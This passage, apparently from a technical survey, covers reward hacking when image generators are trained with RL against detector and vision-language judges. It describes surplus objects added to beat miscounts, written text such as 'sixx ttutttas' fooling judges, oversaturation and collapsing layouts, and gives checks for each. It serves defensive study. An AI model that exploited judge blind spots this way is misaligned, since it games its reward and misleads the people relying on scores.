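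| Giraffes detected | At least one | At least four | Exactly four, all-or-nothing | Exactly four, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For a prompt requesting four giraffes, an image with six earns full marks under the at-least-four rule and half marks under the partial-credit rule, which gives an image with two giraffes the same score. Under the partial-credit rule, one surplus object lowers the reward by 1/N of full marks, where N is the number requested. That is a quarter for a prompt requesting four objects and half for a prompt requesting two.

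GenEval applies an exact rule to only one of its six prompt types. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GENEVAL*, describe these conditions for a pass:

| Prompt type | Number of prompts | Condition | Surplus objects penalised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | the object is present | no |
| Two objects | 99 | both are present | no |
| Counting | 80 | the number detected equals the number asked for | yes |
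| Colours | 94 | the object has the right colour | no |
| Position | 100 | the objects stand in the right relation | no |
| Attribute binding | 100 | each object has its own colour | no |

So five cows pass "a photo of a cow", and 473 of the 553 prompts carry no penalty for surplus objects as such. Ghosh and colleagues reason that a prompt for a single object requires only that the object be present. This is fair when testing generators that weren't trained on the rule, since nothing rewards them for adding cows. But when the same rule serves as a reward, a generator can learn to add cows without being penalized for the surplus.

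The training reward that Liu and colleagues built on GenEval may be stricter because it also checks the count on colour and position prompts. An image with a second bench could lose the whole reward if a correct count means exactly one. They left single-object prompts out of training, and 5 in every 17 training prompts were counting prompts.

### How a detector miscounts

All these rules count boxes, and a detector can return more or fewer boxes than there are objects. The confidence threshold has the largest documented effect. GenEval's detector, Mask2Former, normally keeps boxes with a confidence above 0.3. Ghosh and colleagues found that it returned too many low-confidence boxes when an image contained several objects of one kind, so they raised the threshold to 0.9 for counting prompts. Agreement with human annotators then rose from 0.37 to 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement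 expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The annotators had judged real photographs and images from two generators not trained against this detector. Agreement could be lower on images from a generator trained against it.

A threshold of 0.9 also discards many real objects. In the earlier invented example, only two of the four real giraffes reach it, so the partial-credit rule gives 0.5. If the generator adds two more clearly visible giraffes, the count becomes four and the reward rises to 1, although the picture now contains six. Faint giraffes in the background don't affect the reward because their boxes never reach the threshold.

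Overlapping objects of the same kind cause a similar error, because the detector may draw a single box around several of them. Ghosh and colleagues list such merged boxes among GenEval's known failures. If a prompt asks for four giraffes and the detector draws only three boxes around four overlapping ones, adding a fifth giraffe that stands apart can bring the detected count to four.

A detector can also return several boxes for one object. The usual remedy, non-maximal suppression, keeps the most confident box and deletes others that overlap it heavily. Ghosh and colleagues found that it didn't improve the counts, possibly because boxes around separate fragments hardly overlap. If a tree hides the middle of a giraffe, the neck and hindquarters may each get a box, so one giraffe counts as two. Two giraffes fused into one body with two heads may also get two boxes. An image with three bodies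 could therefore pass when the prompt asks for four giraffes, and training would reinforce the fragments or the fusion along with the rest of the picture.

The detector usually doesn't count duplicated parts of an object. It recognizes 80 kinds of object, and Ghosh and colleagues point out that it can count people but not the fingers on their hands. Similarly, it would count a giraffe with a fifth leg as one giraffe.

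### When an extra copy pays

Suppose the detector finds each giraffe in a picture with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and never detects one that isn't there. The prompt again asks for four giraffes.

| Giraffes drawn | Chance of passing "at least four" | Chance of passing "exactly four" | Average reward with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 41% | 0.80 |
| 5 | 74% | 41% | 0.84 |
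| 6 | 90% | 25% | 0.74 |

Under the at-least rule, each extra giraffe makes an image more likely to pass, because the detector may miss some of the others. The same applies to "a photo of a cow". If the detector recognises a badly drawn cow only half the time, an image with two such cows passes 75% of the time and an image with four passes 94%.

An exact rule limits the surplus but doesn't always remove it. Write p for the probability of detecting each object. If the generator draws the N objects asked for, the chance of counting exactly N is pᴺ. If it draws one more, the chance is (N + 1)pᴺ(1 − p). The extra object therefore pays when

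(N + 1)(1 − p) > 1,

which means that the detector misses more than 1 in N + 1 objects. For a prompt that asks for four, the break-even miss rate is 20%. For two it is 33%, so larger counts are easier to game in this way.

With partial credit, the extra object raises the expected reward whenever the detector finds all N objects less than half the time, which means pᴺ is below one half. For four giraffes, p must be below about 0.84. A team can estimate p by running the detector, at the threshold it will use in training, on images in which people have counted the objects.

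The generator can also raise its reward without drawing extra giraffes, by making the four very easy to detect. If p is 0.95, four giraffes earn 0.95 on average under the partial-credit rule, which is more than any number of extra giraffes earns when p is 0.8. But training can't reinforce such images if the generator never produces them, and five ordinary giraffes may be easier to generate.

### Question-answering judges

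A question-answering judge can miss extra objects for a simpler reason. The answer to "Is there a dog?" is still yes when the picture shows five dogs. A prompt for "a dog" states no number, so a method that splits the prompt into facts may never produce a question about how many dogs there are. Even "Are there four giraffes?" is ambiguous, since a picture of six giraffes contains four. "How many giraffes are there?" is clearer, as long as the answer choices go high enough, which they didn't in TIFA's question about three dogs.

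A test pair with four giraffes in one image and three in the other shows only whether the judge can detect a missing giraffe. To check whether it can detect extra ones, the team also needs pairs with four and five giraffes, and with four and six.

Vision-language models also miscount. In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained BAGEL, an open model that can generate and describe images, to inspect its own picture, write down what is wrong and make a revised version, up to three times. For the prompt "four giraffes", its first image correctly showed four. The model counted three, added one, and kept reporting three when the picture contained five.

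Stronger models' judgments also differ from GenEval's. In a comparison run, Fan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 inspect the images that BAGEL made before any of this training. GenEval's detector had rejected 163 of these images, across all prompt types, and GPT-5.5 accepted 67 of those unchanged. The detector may have been wrong about some of the 67, so 67 in 163 isn't GPT-5.5's error rate. But a reward based on GPT-5.5's judgment would have treated all 67 as finished.

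### Duplicates after training

Hong and colleagues report that training Janus-Pro on Grounding DINO or ORM frequently produced duplicated or distorted objects. One example is the prompt "a photo of a cow", for which a presence rule accepts any number of cows. Other images show duplicated limbs and overlapping outlines, and their poster also lists extra heads. They show these failures in figures but don't report how often they occurred in either the trained models or the starting one.

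The same failures appeared in training on HPS, which predicts human preference and doesn't count objects. Generating extra objects in case the detector misses some can't explain those failures. A more likely common cause is that none of the rewards reliably penalises duplicates, so they can spread in the same way as the melting bench.

The realism scores are also more mixed than the pictures suggest. On WISE, a benchmark scored by GPT-4o, the smaller Janus-Pro's realism rose from 0.36 to 0.41 after training on Grounding DINO and to 0.48 after training on ORM. The larger version's realism fell from 0.55 to 0.52 with Grounding DINO and rose to 0.58 with ORM. Duplicates could have become more common without lowering these averages, but the averages alone are weak evidence that most images got worse.

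In one example from Fan and colleagues, the prompt was "a turtle on the bottom of a chair". The first image showed a turtle sitting on top of the chair and scored 0.00 for position. The model's revision scored 0.98. According to the model's own description, the revision still had a turtle on the chair but also had a second one on the ground, which satisfied the position rule. The score came from a benchmark that uses another detector, UniDet, and played no part in training. If it had been the reward, GRPO would have strongly favoured the image with two turtles over the one with a single turtle in the wrong place. This is a single example that Fan and colleagues selected to show successful repairs, and the model that described the turtles also miscounted the giraffes, so its description may be wrong.

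By contrast, GenEval's exact-count rule passed the original giraffe image and failed every revision, so the fifth giraffe came from the model's miscount and brought no reward. A rule requiring at least four giraffes would have passed the image with five.

### Evidence that training improves counting

The best evidence that detector rewards teach generators more than just to add objects comes from Liu and colleagues. They trained a generator on prompts for two, three or four objects, then tested it on prompts for five or six. Accuracy rose from 0.13 to 0.48. On GenEval's standard counting prompts, which ask for two to four objects, it rose from 0.50 to 0.95. If the generator had only learned to draw more objects, it would have improved on five and six but become worse on two and three. The gains on both sets of prompts suggest that it learned to follow the number in the prompt.

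However, the same kind of detector scored both tests, so any detector errors the generator had learned to exploit would affect both. A picture of six objects, one of them half hidden, could still pass as five. Liu and colleagues also don't say how many of the remaining 52%, the failures, had too few objects and how many had too many.

T2I-CompBench++ provides a partial check, since it scores counts using UniDet and its prompts are quite unlike the training prompts. The counting score rose from 0.59 to 0.68, so some of the improvement carries over to a different detector. The smaller gain doesn't show that the rest of the improvement came from gaming the reward, because the prompts and the scoring formula also changed.

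Fan and colleagues trained a model with a reward that gives full marks only for an exact count. An image with the wrong number of objects gets at most half marks, and less the further off the count is. Over 1,000 updates, the reward on position prompts rose from about 0.5 to about 1.0, but the reward on counting prompts stayed flat. After training, 67.5% of the model's first images for GenEval's 80 counting prompts had the right number of objects, as did the same share of its final revisions.

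Equal percentages on the same prompts mean that the revisions broke as many correct counts as they repaired. The giraffes are an example of a broken count. In one repair, the image for a prompt asking for three kites went from four kites to three. Fan and colleagues attribute the flat result to the exact rule and to edits that don't yet change the number of objects reliably.

The trained model's accuracy was still ten percentage points higher than before this stage of training, when it was 57.5% after revisions. But that is a difference of eight prompts, with one image for each, and could be chance. The model's UniDet number score rose from 0.62 to 0.64 over the same stage.

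An exact rule can teach counting, since Liu and colleagues saw a large gain with one. They trained image generation, while Fan and colleagues trained only the revisions, and the two teams used different models. Fan and colleagues also drew just two prompts per update, or roughly 470 counting prompts over the whole run. Their result is only limited evidence that the rule resists gaming, because their model found no way to raise the counting reward, either by counting better or by gaming the rule.

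### Checking the counts by hand

A team can find out whether its own generator has learned to add copies by counting objects in a sample of images. It takes 100 counting prompts that weren't used in training and generates one image for each with the starting generator and one with the trained generator, from the same starting noise. Someone who doesn't know which generator made which image then counts the objects. The counter should record fragments and fused bodies separately, and note any written numerals, since writing can hide a miscount from a question-answering judge. An invented result might look like this:

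| Images out of 100 | Starting generator | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| Right number, by the detector | 50 | 95 |
| Right number, by hand | 52 | 75 |
| Too few, by hand | 33 | 3 |
| Too many, by hand | 15 | 22 |

In this example, the generator improved by 23 percentage points, rather than the 45 the detector measured. Of the 25 remaining errors, 22 are surplus objects, compared with 15 of 48 before training. The increase from 15 to 22 could be chance in a sample of this size, so the team would need more images to show that training made surplus objects more common. The 20-point gap between the detector and the hand count is too large to be chance, and the images that account for it are the ones to look at first.

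Prompts that ask for a single object need a separate sample, because GenEval's score for them doesn't drop when an image contains extra copies of the object. If "a photo of a cow" produced an average of 1.1 cows per image before training and 1.6 after, the score would not have changed. The average number of copies per image is enough to detect the surplus.

Detectors can extend the check to thousands of images. The team first recounts with the same detector at several confidence thresholds. Four clearly drawn giraffes should give a count of four at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the count rises from four to seven as the threshold falls, the extra detections are either borderline objects or spurious boxes, and a person should look at the image. The team then repeats the count with a detector of a different design, at a threshold chosen to match hand counts on a separate set of images. Two detectors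 trained on the same photographs may make the same mistakes, so the team should use the hand count even when both detectors agree on a different number.

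## Written words in place of pictures

A generator can also pass a counting check by writing the required number in the picture instead of correcting the number of objects. This works on judges that treat text in an image as evidence of what the image shows. Security researchers use the term typographic attack for writing in an image that makes a vision model identify the thing named instead of the thing shown. In their experiments, a person adds the misleading words on purpose, but a generator can learn to do the same during training because images with writing score higher.

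### The turtles

The clearest case comes from *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), in which Black, Janner and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.4, an early open generator, with LLaVA as the judge. When the prompts had the form "n animals", the generator learned to write text that loosely resembled the requested number. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

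In the paper's main experiment with LLaVA, the model answers the question "what is happening in this image?", and the reward is the similarity between its answer and the prompt. The similarity measure, BERTScore recall, matches each word of the prompt with the most similar word in the answer and averages the similarities. Appendix A, which reports the turtle images, gives no separate question or score for the counting run. That run may have used the same question or one about the number of animals, since Black and colleagues say that any question could be used.

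If LLaVA was asked the same question, it could have given a high-scoring answer without making a mistake. For the prompt "six turtles", it might answer "a group of turtles under the words 'six turtles'", which would be accurate and would score high because it contains every word of the prompt. Black and colleagues instead say that LLaVA mistook the text for the number of animals. Either way, the generator gets the reward without drawing six turtles.

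The paper illustrates the effect in a single figure and doesn't report how many images contained writing, how much the writing raised the reward, or when in training it appeared. The case therefore shows that training can find this exploit, but not how often it does.

Black and colleagues also trained the generator on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", which combined one of 45 animals with one of three activities. After training, the images matched their prompts much better, and the paper mentions no writing in them. A likely reason for the difference is that the generator could learn to draw the activities, while drawing exactly six turtles was harder than writing something like "six".

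The dolphin prompt also shows how a trick could spread from one prompt to another. Before training, the generator never produced a dolphin on a bike, so this prompt alone would have given it nothing to learn from. It improved only because training on the other prompts carried over. Similarly, a generator rewarded for writing words in place of six turtles could start doing the same when asked for seven zebras.

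### Why a word can pass for a thing

CLIP was trained on pictures paired with captions, and the writing in a picture often reappears in its caption. A photograph of a bakery may have the word "bakery" both above the door and in its caption. CLIP then learns to associate that caption with both the look of a bakery and the written word.

*QuISE* (2026), which proposes a defence against typographic attacks, credits Goh and colleagues with discovering them. In 2021 they showed that a misleading label in an image can override the depicted object when CLIP classifies it. A year later, Materzyńska and colleagues linked this to how CLIP's image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers, entangles written and visual concepts. LLaVA uses an image encoder from CLIP, so it probably inherited some of the problem.

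A judge must be able to read to check whether an image matches a prompt for a shop sign that says "open". Reading becomes a problem when the judge rewards an image of the word "cup" as if it showed a cup.

### How easily writing misleads current models

The broadest measurement comes from SCAM, a benchmark of real and synthetic typographic attacks. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of such attacks on household robots, SCAM covered 99 vision-language models, and misleading text lowered their accuracy by 26% on average. Synthetic text had much the same effect as real handwriting, so a team can make its test images with editing software. A team can't predict how its own judge will behave from this average, because the 99 models may differ widely.

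*Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025) tested vision-language models that score the output of image generators, a setup closer to a training reward. It edited the images without changing their content, for example by adjusting the brightness or laying text over them, and these edits raised the scores in several evaluation formats. Changing the models' instructions only partly solved the problem.

Text could affect a score just by covering part of the image. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) separated this effect from that of the words' meaning. Vision-language models had to decide whether an image was real or AI-generated. Random text caused some errors, but misleading labels and instructions caused more, even though the instructions matched the random text in character count and appearance. This held for both commercial and open models.

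In principle, a generator could raise its reward by writing an instruction to the judge, such as "answer yes", in the image. But it would first have to produce such an instruction by chance, and given the prompt "six turtles", it is much more likely to write "turtles".

### Which rewards are exposed

Rewards that compare a description of the image with the prompt are the most vulnerable to written words, because even an accurate description can quote them. When the reward depends on a question such as "is there a cup?", writing "cup" in the image earns the point only if the judge mistakes the word for the object.

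For the prompt "six turtles", VQAScore uses the question "Does this figure show 'six turtles'?" Because the prompt is in quotation marks, an image containing the written words literally shows what the question describes. A designer can reword the question to exclude writing, but the results on changing a judge's instructions suggest that this won't fully work.

A reward based on image-text similarity doesn't use a question that could be reworded. Writing the prompt in the image can directly raise CLIP's similarity score. Preference models built on CLIP, such as PickScore, may have the same weakness.

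Detectors with a fixed list of labels should be harder to mislead with written words. GenEval's detector was trained on outlined objects without captions, so it probably didn't learn to associate the written word "cup" with cups. Writing "six" in an image also doesn't increase the number of objects detected. GenEval's colour check may be an exception because it uses CLIP to name each object's colour. Painting the word "red" on a green bench might earn the point for a red bench.

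Written words might also fool open-set detectors, since these match regions of the image with names given as text. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) tested RegionCLIP, an open-set detector built on CLIP, and found that its detections got worse when text was inserted into the box around every object in two standard collections of photographs. But each box still contained a real object, so the test doesn't show that the detector would mistake a word on a blank wall for the object it names. Grounding DINO also has a different design from RegionCLIP, so a team that trains on it should test it with images that contain the word but not the object.

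### Why better spelling makes this easier

The turtle case shows that a generator doesn't need to spell well to exploit a judge. Better spelling still helps, because it makes usable words more common. If a generator writes a readable word from the prompt, without being asked to, in one image out of 1,000, a group of 24 images has a 2.4% chance of containing such an image. At one in 100, the chance is 21%. If that image alone outscores the rest of its group, it pushes the generator strongly towards writing.

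Good spelling also makes the trick harder to catch, because a penalty on garbled text would apply to "sixx ttutttas" but not to a neatly lettered "six turtles".

Spelling is no obstacle at all when a language model draws by writing code. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, trained the language model Qwen-2.5-7B to write SVG, a format that describes a picture as shapes, lines and text. Software turns the code into an image. The main part of the reward is then

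r = (cos(t, v) + 1) / 2,

where t and v are the representations of the caption and the image in a CLIP-type model, and the cosine measures how similar they are. Drawing a street scene in SVG takes many lines of code, but a single line can print the whole caption without a spelling mistake.

Chen and colleagues prohibited text elements because CLIP rewards "can be gamed by rendering the caption verbatim" (Appendix D.3). A program that contains any of SVG's three text tags receives a total reward of zero, however well its drawing matches the caption. In the appendix, they don't report whether the model had been printing captions, or how often.

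The ban on text tags also applied during evaluation, so the tags can't explain the model's gain on compositional prompts. Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview score the images, and the average rose from 8.8 to 60.8 out of 100. The model could still have drawn letters out of lines and curves, but this takes much more code than a text tag. An ordinary image generator has no such tag to ban, because its letters are made of pixels like the rest of the picture.

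### When the prompt asks for text

Many prompts do call for writing, such as a bakery sign with the words "fresh bread". Developers train generators to produce it with a reward based on how closely the text detected in the image matches the text requested in the prompt. The writing can still crowd out the rest of the picture.

In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained two generators on such a reward without a KL penalty. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 480 steps with the method of Liu and colleagues, and FLUX.1-dev for 540 steps with a related method. Image quality in the table is the average of three preference models' scores, with the starting generator set to 1.

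| Generator | Text accuracy | GenEval score | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, before | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, after | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| FLUX.1-dev, before | 0.60 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| FLUX.1-dev, after | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.96 |

Wang and colleagues show selected images from successive stages of training, in which the text takes up more and more space. By the end, the generator produces correct text and little else that the prompt asked for. They don't measure the area that the text covers. A plausible cause is that large letters are easier to read, while the reward gives no credit for the bread or the shop.

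The damage can be avoided without giving up accurate text. Wang and colleagues' modified training method brought Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to a text accuracy of 0.93 and kept image quality at 0.99. FLUX.1-dev also lost much less quality than Stable Diffusion did under ordinary training, and its GenEval score didn't change.

### Garbled text that nobody asked for

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe another problem, garbled or unrequested text in images. They trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter image generator, on a combination of a human-preference model and checklists answered by a vision-language model. They then examined 205 failures from their best version at that stage, and text errors of this kind were one of two recurring faults. In one image, nonsense strings appear on a napkin,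 although the prompt included no request for text.

Nonsense text on a napkin doesn't name anything in the prompt, so it can't work the way "sixx ttutttas" did. Ban and colleagues observe that some reward models encourage such text, but they don't explain why. This may be a side effect of a preference for detail, since menus, labels and packaging usually have print on them. They also don't say how many of the 205 failures involved text.

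The generator may have produced some of this text before the extra training. The official instructions for expanding FLUX.2 prompts recommend giving the exact words for any sign, label or screen, and warn that the generator otherwise produces gibberish. A team that finds gibberish in its images after training therefore has to check whether the original generator produced it too.

Ban and colleagues saw no clear reward hacking when they trained Ideogram 4, a generator known for its text rendering. Its text rendering got worse during training, so they added a reward for accurate text. A generator that renders text well could exploit a judge by putting words in its images, but it won't necessarily do so.

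### Testing for written shortcuts

A team can first test the judge on existing image sets. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) lists several. RTA-100 has 1,000 images across 100 categories, and a smaller set has 171 images of everyday objects with misleading sticky notes. A third places words in neon signs, speech balloons, street signs, billboards, engraved plates, sculpted letters and watermarks. This set is especially useful because a generator may also blend words into the scene. For each image, the team asks the judge whether the thing named in the writing is present, and counts each "yes" as a false positive.

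After training, the most direct test is to cover the writing and score the image again. Software that detects text finds the regions, and the team paints over them in a neutral colour. Covering part of an image can change its score for other reasons, so the team also makes a control version in which it covers an equal area with no text or requested objects. The effect of the writing is then

effect of writing = (score with background covered) − (score with writing covered).

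The invented scores below are for an image of eight turtles with the words "six turtles" above them:

| Version of the image | Score for "six turtles" |
|---|---|
| unchanged | 0.90 |
| background covered | 0.86 |
| writing covered | 0.40 |
| writing replaced with random letters | 0.45 |

The writing adds 0.46 to the score. Random letters in its place add almost nothing, so the judge is responding to the meaning of the words. The team can also test this by changing the words to "nine turtles" and asking the judge how many turtles there are. If the answer changes from six to nine, the judge is taking the number from the writing.

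The team should look at the covered images before trusting the scores, because text detectors can miss badly formed letters like those in "ttutttas", and painting over a label on a cup may hide the cup too. The team could also rescore whole training groups with the writing covered. If this often changes which image scores highest, the writing is influencing what the generator learns.

This test shows whether writing raises the score, but not whether training has made writing more common. To measure that, the team can compare the starting and trained generators as in the hand count of objects, but on prompts that don't ask for text. Suppose 300 prompts give 6 images with unrequested text before training and 27 after, a rise from 2% to 9%, which is too large to be chance. The team should then sort the 27 images by the content of the writing. Words from the prompt suggest that the generator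 is exploiting the judge's ability to read text, while nonsense suggests the problem that Ban and colleagues found.

A text-accuracy score can't replace this count. The check in *PromptEcho* (2026), for example, gives full marks whenever the prompt doesn't ask for text, regardless of what is written in the image. The text reward that Ban and colleagues added for Ideogram 4 skips such prompts.

Prompts that ask for text need an exemption, or correct shop signs will be counted as faults. Some prompts are harder to classify, since a street scene can reasonably include signs that the prompt doesn't mention. *WeLM-Image* (2026) therefore labels every prompt in advance. Any visible text lowers the reward where text would be out of place, but only incorrect or illegible text does where it is optional. The second rule wouldn't penalise a correctly spelled "six turtles" on a beach sign, so the team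 should still cover the writing in those images and score them again.

The labels should also describe the prompt that the generator receives. Many systems expand the user's prompt first, and the instructions for FLUX.2 tell the rewriting model to add wording for signs and labels in the image. The generator may therefore have been instructed to write text that the user never requested.

For the exempt prompts, the team can measure how much of each image the text covers. If lettering on bakery signs covers 10% of the image before training and 40% after, the text is growing as it did for Wang and colleagues, and a person should check whether the images still show a bakery.

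## Oversaturated subjects and repeated layouts

Training on these rewards can make objects larger and colors brighter, just as it can enlarge the lettering on a bakery sign. A detector finds a large giraffe in the middle of the frame more reliably than a small one at the edge, and a vision-language model is likely to score a bright red bench higher than a faded one. The prompt "a giraffe beside a red bench" specifies neither a close-up nor fresh paint, but if images with these features score higher on average, training makes them more common.

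A large, bright giraffe is a fault only as part of a pattern across many images, in which every animal fills the frame and every pair of objects stands side by side. A fifth giraffe or the word "cup" on an empty table is a mistake even in a single image.

### Why clear pictures score higher

A large object gives the judge more detail, and the frame is less likely to cut off an object in the centre. A plain background has nothing the judge could mistake for the object. This matters most when the prompt specifies an exact number of objects, because a correct image fails if the judge counts a tree trunk as a giraffe. Strong colours help when the judge has to name a colour, as in GenEval's colour check, because brick red is closer to brown than pure red is.

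How long training keeps favouring such images depends on the form of the reward. Suppose a detector returns these confidences for a single giraffe drawn at different sizes (the numbers are invented):

| Share of the image the giraffe covers | Reward equal to the confidence | Pass-or-fail reward, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.40 | 0 |
| 8% | 0.75 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.92 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 1 |

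Under the pass-or-fail rule, a giraffe that covers 8% of the image gets the same reward as one that covers 60%. If the reward is the detector's confidence, the largest giraffe scores 0.05 more than the next largest. That gap is small, but once every image in a group plainly shows a giraffe, GRPO's normalisation can magnify it enough that training reinforces images based on the giraffe's size. A reward based on the probability of "yes" works the same way when one image gets 0.98 and another 0.99.

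A pass-or-fail rule still leaves some pressure towards larger objects, because confidence varies between similar images. If giraffes at 8% pass nine times in ten and giraffes at 25% always pass, training favours the larger ones. The difference grows with four giraffes, because all four smaller ones pass only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). A higher threshold also makes the pressure last longer. At the 0.9 that GenEval uses for counting prompts, only the two largest giraffes in the table pass.

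A yes-probability stops rewarding clarity if it reaches its maximum of 1.0. When Hong and colleagues tested ORM, it often gave both images in a pair the same score, and in two of the four examples they print, that score is 1.0.

Before training, a team can test whether the reward favours particular visual features, using images that people have judged correct. The team enlarges the subject, raises the colour saturation or blurs the background, one change at a time, and scores each version. None of these edits affects whether an image matches a plain prompt, so if an edit raises the score, the generator is likely to learn it.

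### Oversaturation under preference rewards

The clearest reports of garish colour involve rewards that predict human preference, rather than rewards that check whether the image matches the prompt. Hong and colleagues found that Janus-Pro trained on HPS tended to produce vibrant backgrounds and striking colours, often to the point of looking unrealistic. Training on HPS and Grounding DINO together didn't fix this.

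*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a more abrupt failure. When FLUX.1-dev was trained on HPSv2, the reward kept rising, but image quality collapsed around step 160, with severe oversaturation. When the same generator was trained on UnifiedReward, which scores both quality and match with the prompt, the images instead became unnaturally dark. Both runs used the same 5,000 prompts and the same training method, so the images must have failed differently because of the reward model.

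The *Pref-GRPO* paper attributes both failures to GRPO's normalisation, which magnifies small differences in score. HPSv2's scores within a group are closer together than UnifiedReward's, which is consistent with the HPSv2 run collapsing earlier. But normalisation can explain only how strongly training favours higher-scoring images, not why the images become vivid in one run and dark in the other.

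Oversaturation doesn't always occur, even with the same generator and judge. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) also trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 in *GARDO*. They report that GRPO improved the images overall but added unnecessary or even unwanted details, and they don't mention oversaturation. Their run used a KL penalty and a different set of prompts, either of which could explain the difference.

Other scores for visual appeal are a poor check for oversaturation. *Pref-GRPO* describes the images produced after training on HPSv2 as oversaturated, yet three scores not used in that training rose slightly: PickScore from 22.42 to 22.62, ImageReward from 1.27 to 1.34 and Aesthetic Score from 6.13 to 6.20. Similarly, after the larger Janus-Pro was trained on HPS, GPT-4o's rating of its aesthetics rose from 0.55 to 0.65, while the rating of its realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47. For the smaller version,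 both ratings rose. If most models of visual appeal give vivid colour high scores, checking one against another will not reveal oversaturation.

Both teams identified oversaturation by looking at the images, and neither paper gives a measurement of colour. One is easy to make. For a pixel whose red, green and blue values run from 0 to 1,

colourfulness = largest value − smallest value.

A pixel's colourfulness can be measured as its largest colour channel minus its smallest. Grey scores 0, a brick red of (0.70, 0.30, 0.25) scores 0.45, and pure red scores 1. A common definition of saturation divides this difference by the largest channel. That would give an almost black pixel of (0.02, 0, 0) the maximum score, overstating the colourfulness of dark images like those from the UnifiedReward run. A team can average colourfulness and brightness over each image and compare the starting and trained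 generators on the same prompts. It can also compare both with real photographs of the same subjects, since the starting generator's colours may already be too dull or too vivid.

### Simpler scenes under detector and question-answering rewards

When Hong and colleagues trained a generator with Grounding DINO or ORM as the reward, it produced simpler scenes built around the requested objects. They judge that the images matched the prompts better but lost diversity and realism. These observations also come from looking at the images. The paper doesn't report how much of the frame the objects filled or how much background remained. The loss of realism is uncertain, because GPT-4o's realism ratings went up in three of the four runs with these rewards.

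The scores Hong and colleagues report for Grounding DINO are round numbers such as 0.4, 0.9 and 1.0, so they look like partial credit assigned by rules rather than the detector's raw confidences. If so, the reward didn't keep rising as objects got larger, and simple scenes probably became more common because they pass the detector's checks more reliably.

He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the GenEval reward without a KL penalty and got noisy images with blurred backgrounds. Blur could help a detector by removing shapes that might cause false positives. But they also saw blurry backgrounds after training on a text-accuracy reward, which doesn't involve detecting objects. A simpler explanation is that neither reward measures background quality, so training doesn't preserve it. The editing test described above can help distinguish these explanations. If blurring the background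 of a good image doesn't raise its score, the reward isn't selecting for blur.

In a separate experiment, Black and colleagues deliberately rewarded simplicity by favoring images that compress into small JPEG files. The generator removed the background and smoothed the rest, so a generator can readily learn to simplify its scenes when simple scenes score higher. File size is also a useful measure of the problem, because plainer images make smaller files at a fixed resolution and compression setting.

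To track subject size, the team can measure the share of the image inside each object's box. This takes almost no extra work with a detector reward because the detector already outputs the boxes. If the median share for "a photo of a cow" rises from 30% before training to 55% after, the model is drawing larger cows, even if the GenEval score is the same.

### The drift towards cartoons

When Black and colleagues trained on LLaVA's descriptions of animals doing human activities, nearly all the images also became more cartoon-like or artistic, although the reward didn't specify a style.

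They offer two possible explanations. First, in the generator's original training data, an animal riding a bike or washing dishes is more likely to be a cartoon than a photograph, so a generator that learns to draw a bear washing dishes may also pick up the cartoon style. Second, LLaVA, the judge, may recognise the content of simple, cartoon-like images more easily and so score them higher.

The cartoon style is a side effect of learning to draw the scene if it came from the original data, but a form of gaming if it came from a bias in LLaVA. Black and colleagues don't test which explanation is right. One test would be to have LLaVA describe photographic and cartoon versions of the same scenes. If the cartoons score higher, LLaVA is at least part of the cause.

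The cause is clearer in another experiment, where a generator trained to score well on a predictor of aesthetic quality shifted from naturalistic images to artistic drawings. The predictor had learned from human ratings, and the highest-rated images were mostly artwork.

Detector rewards allow the same drift. GenEval begins its prompts with "a photo of" but doesn't check that the image looks like a photograph, so a cartoon cow passes if the detector recognises it as a cow.

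### How one layout takes over

A generator can also settle on one arrangement of objects for every prompt of the same kind. Narrow prompt sets make this easier. Black and colleagues used only 135 animal-and-activity prompts, all with the same form. GenEval's position prompts each name two objects and a relation. Putting the first object in the left half of the frame and the second in the right half satisfies every "left of" prompt, and putting the first in the top half and the second in the bottom half satisfies every "above" prompt.

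GRPO can then favour whichever arrangement succeeds first. Suppose only one of 24 images for "a bench left of a bear" passes, and it shows the two side by side, equally large, on grass. Its advantage is very large, so the whole arrangement becomes more probable, including the equal sizes and the grass. Later groups contain more images like it, while other arrangements, such as a bear standing some way behind the bench, keep failing because the generator can't yet draw them well. By the time the side-by-side images pass reliably, nearly every image in a group may look like that. The scores then tie, so they provide no signal to bring the other arrangements back.

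This selection may be weaker when all the images in a group start from the same noise, as they do in *Pref-GRPO* and He et al. The shared noise probably makes their layouts more alike, and a layout that every image shares earns no advantage.

Arrangements that all pass can still crowd each other out if their scores differ slightly. He and colleagues give a formula for the best possible generator under a KL penalty of strength β. For two images x₁ and x₂ with rewards R(x₁) and R(x₂),

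p(x₁) / p(x₂) = [p_start(x₁) / p_start(x₂)] × exp((R(x₁) − R(x₂)) / β),

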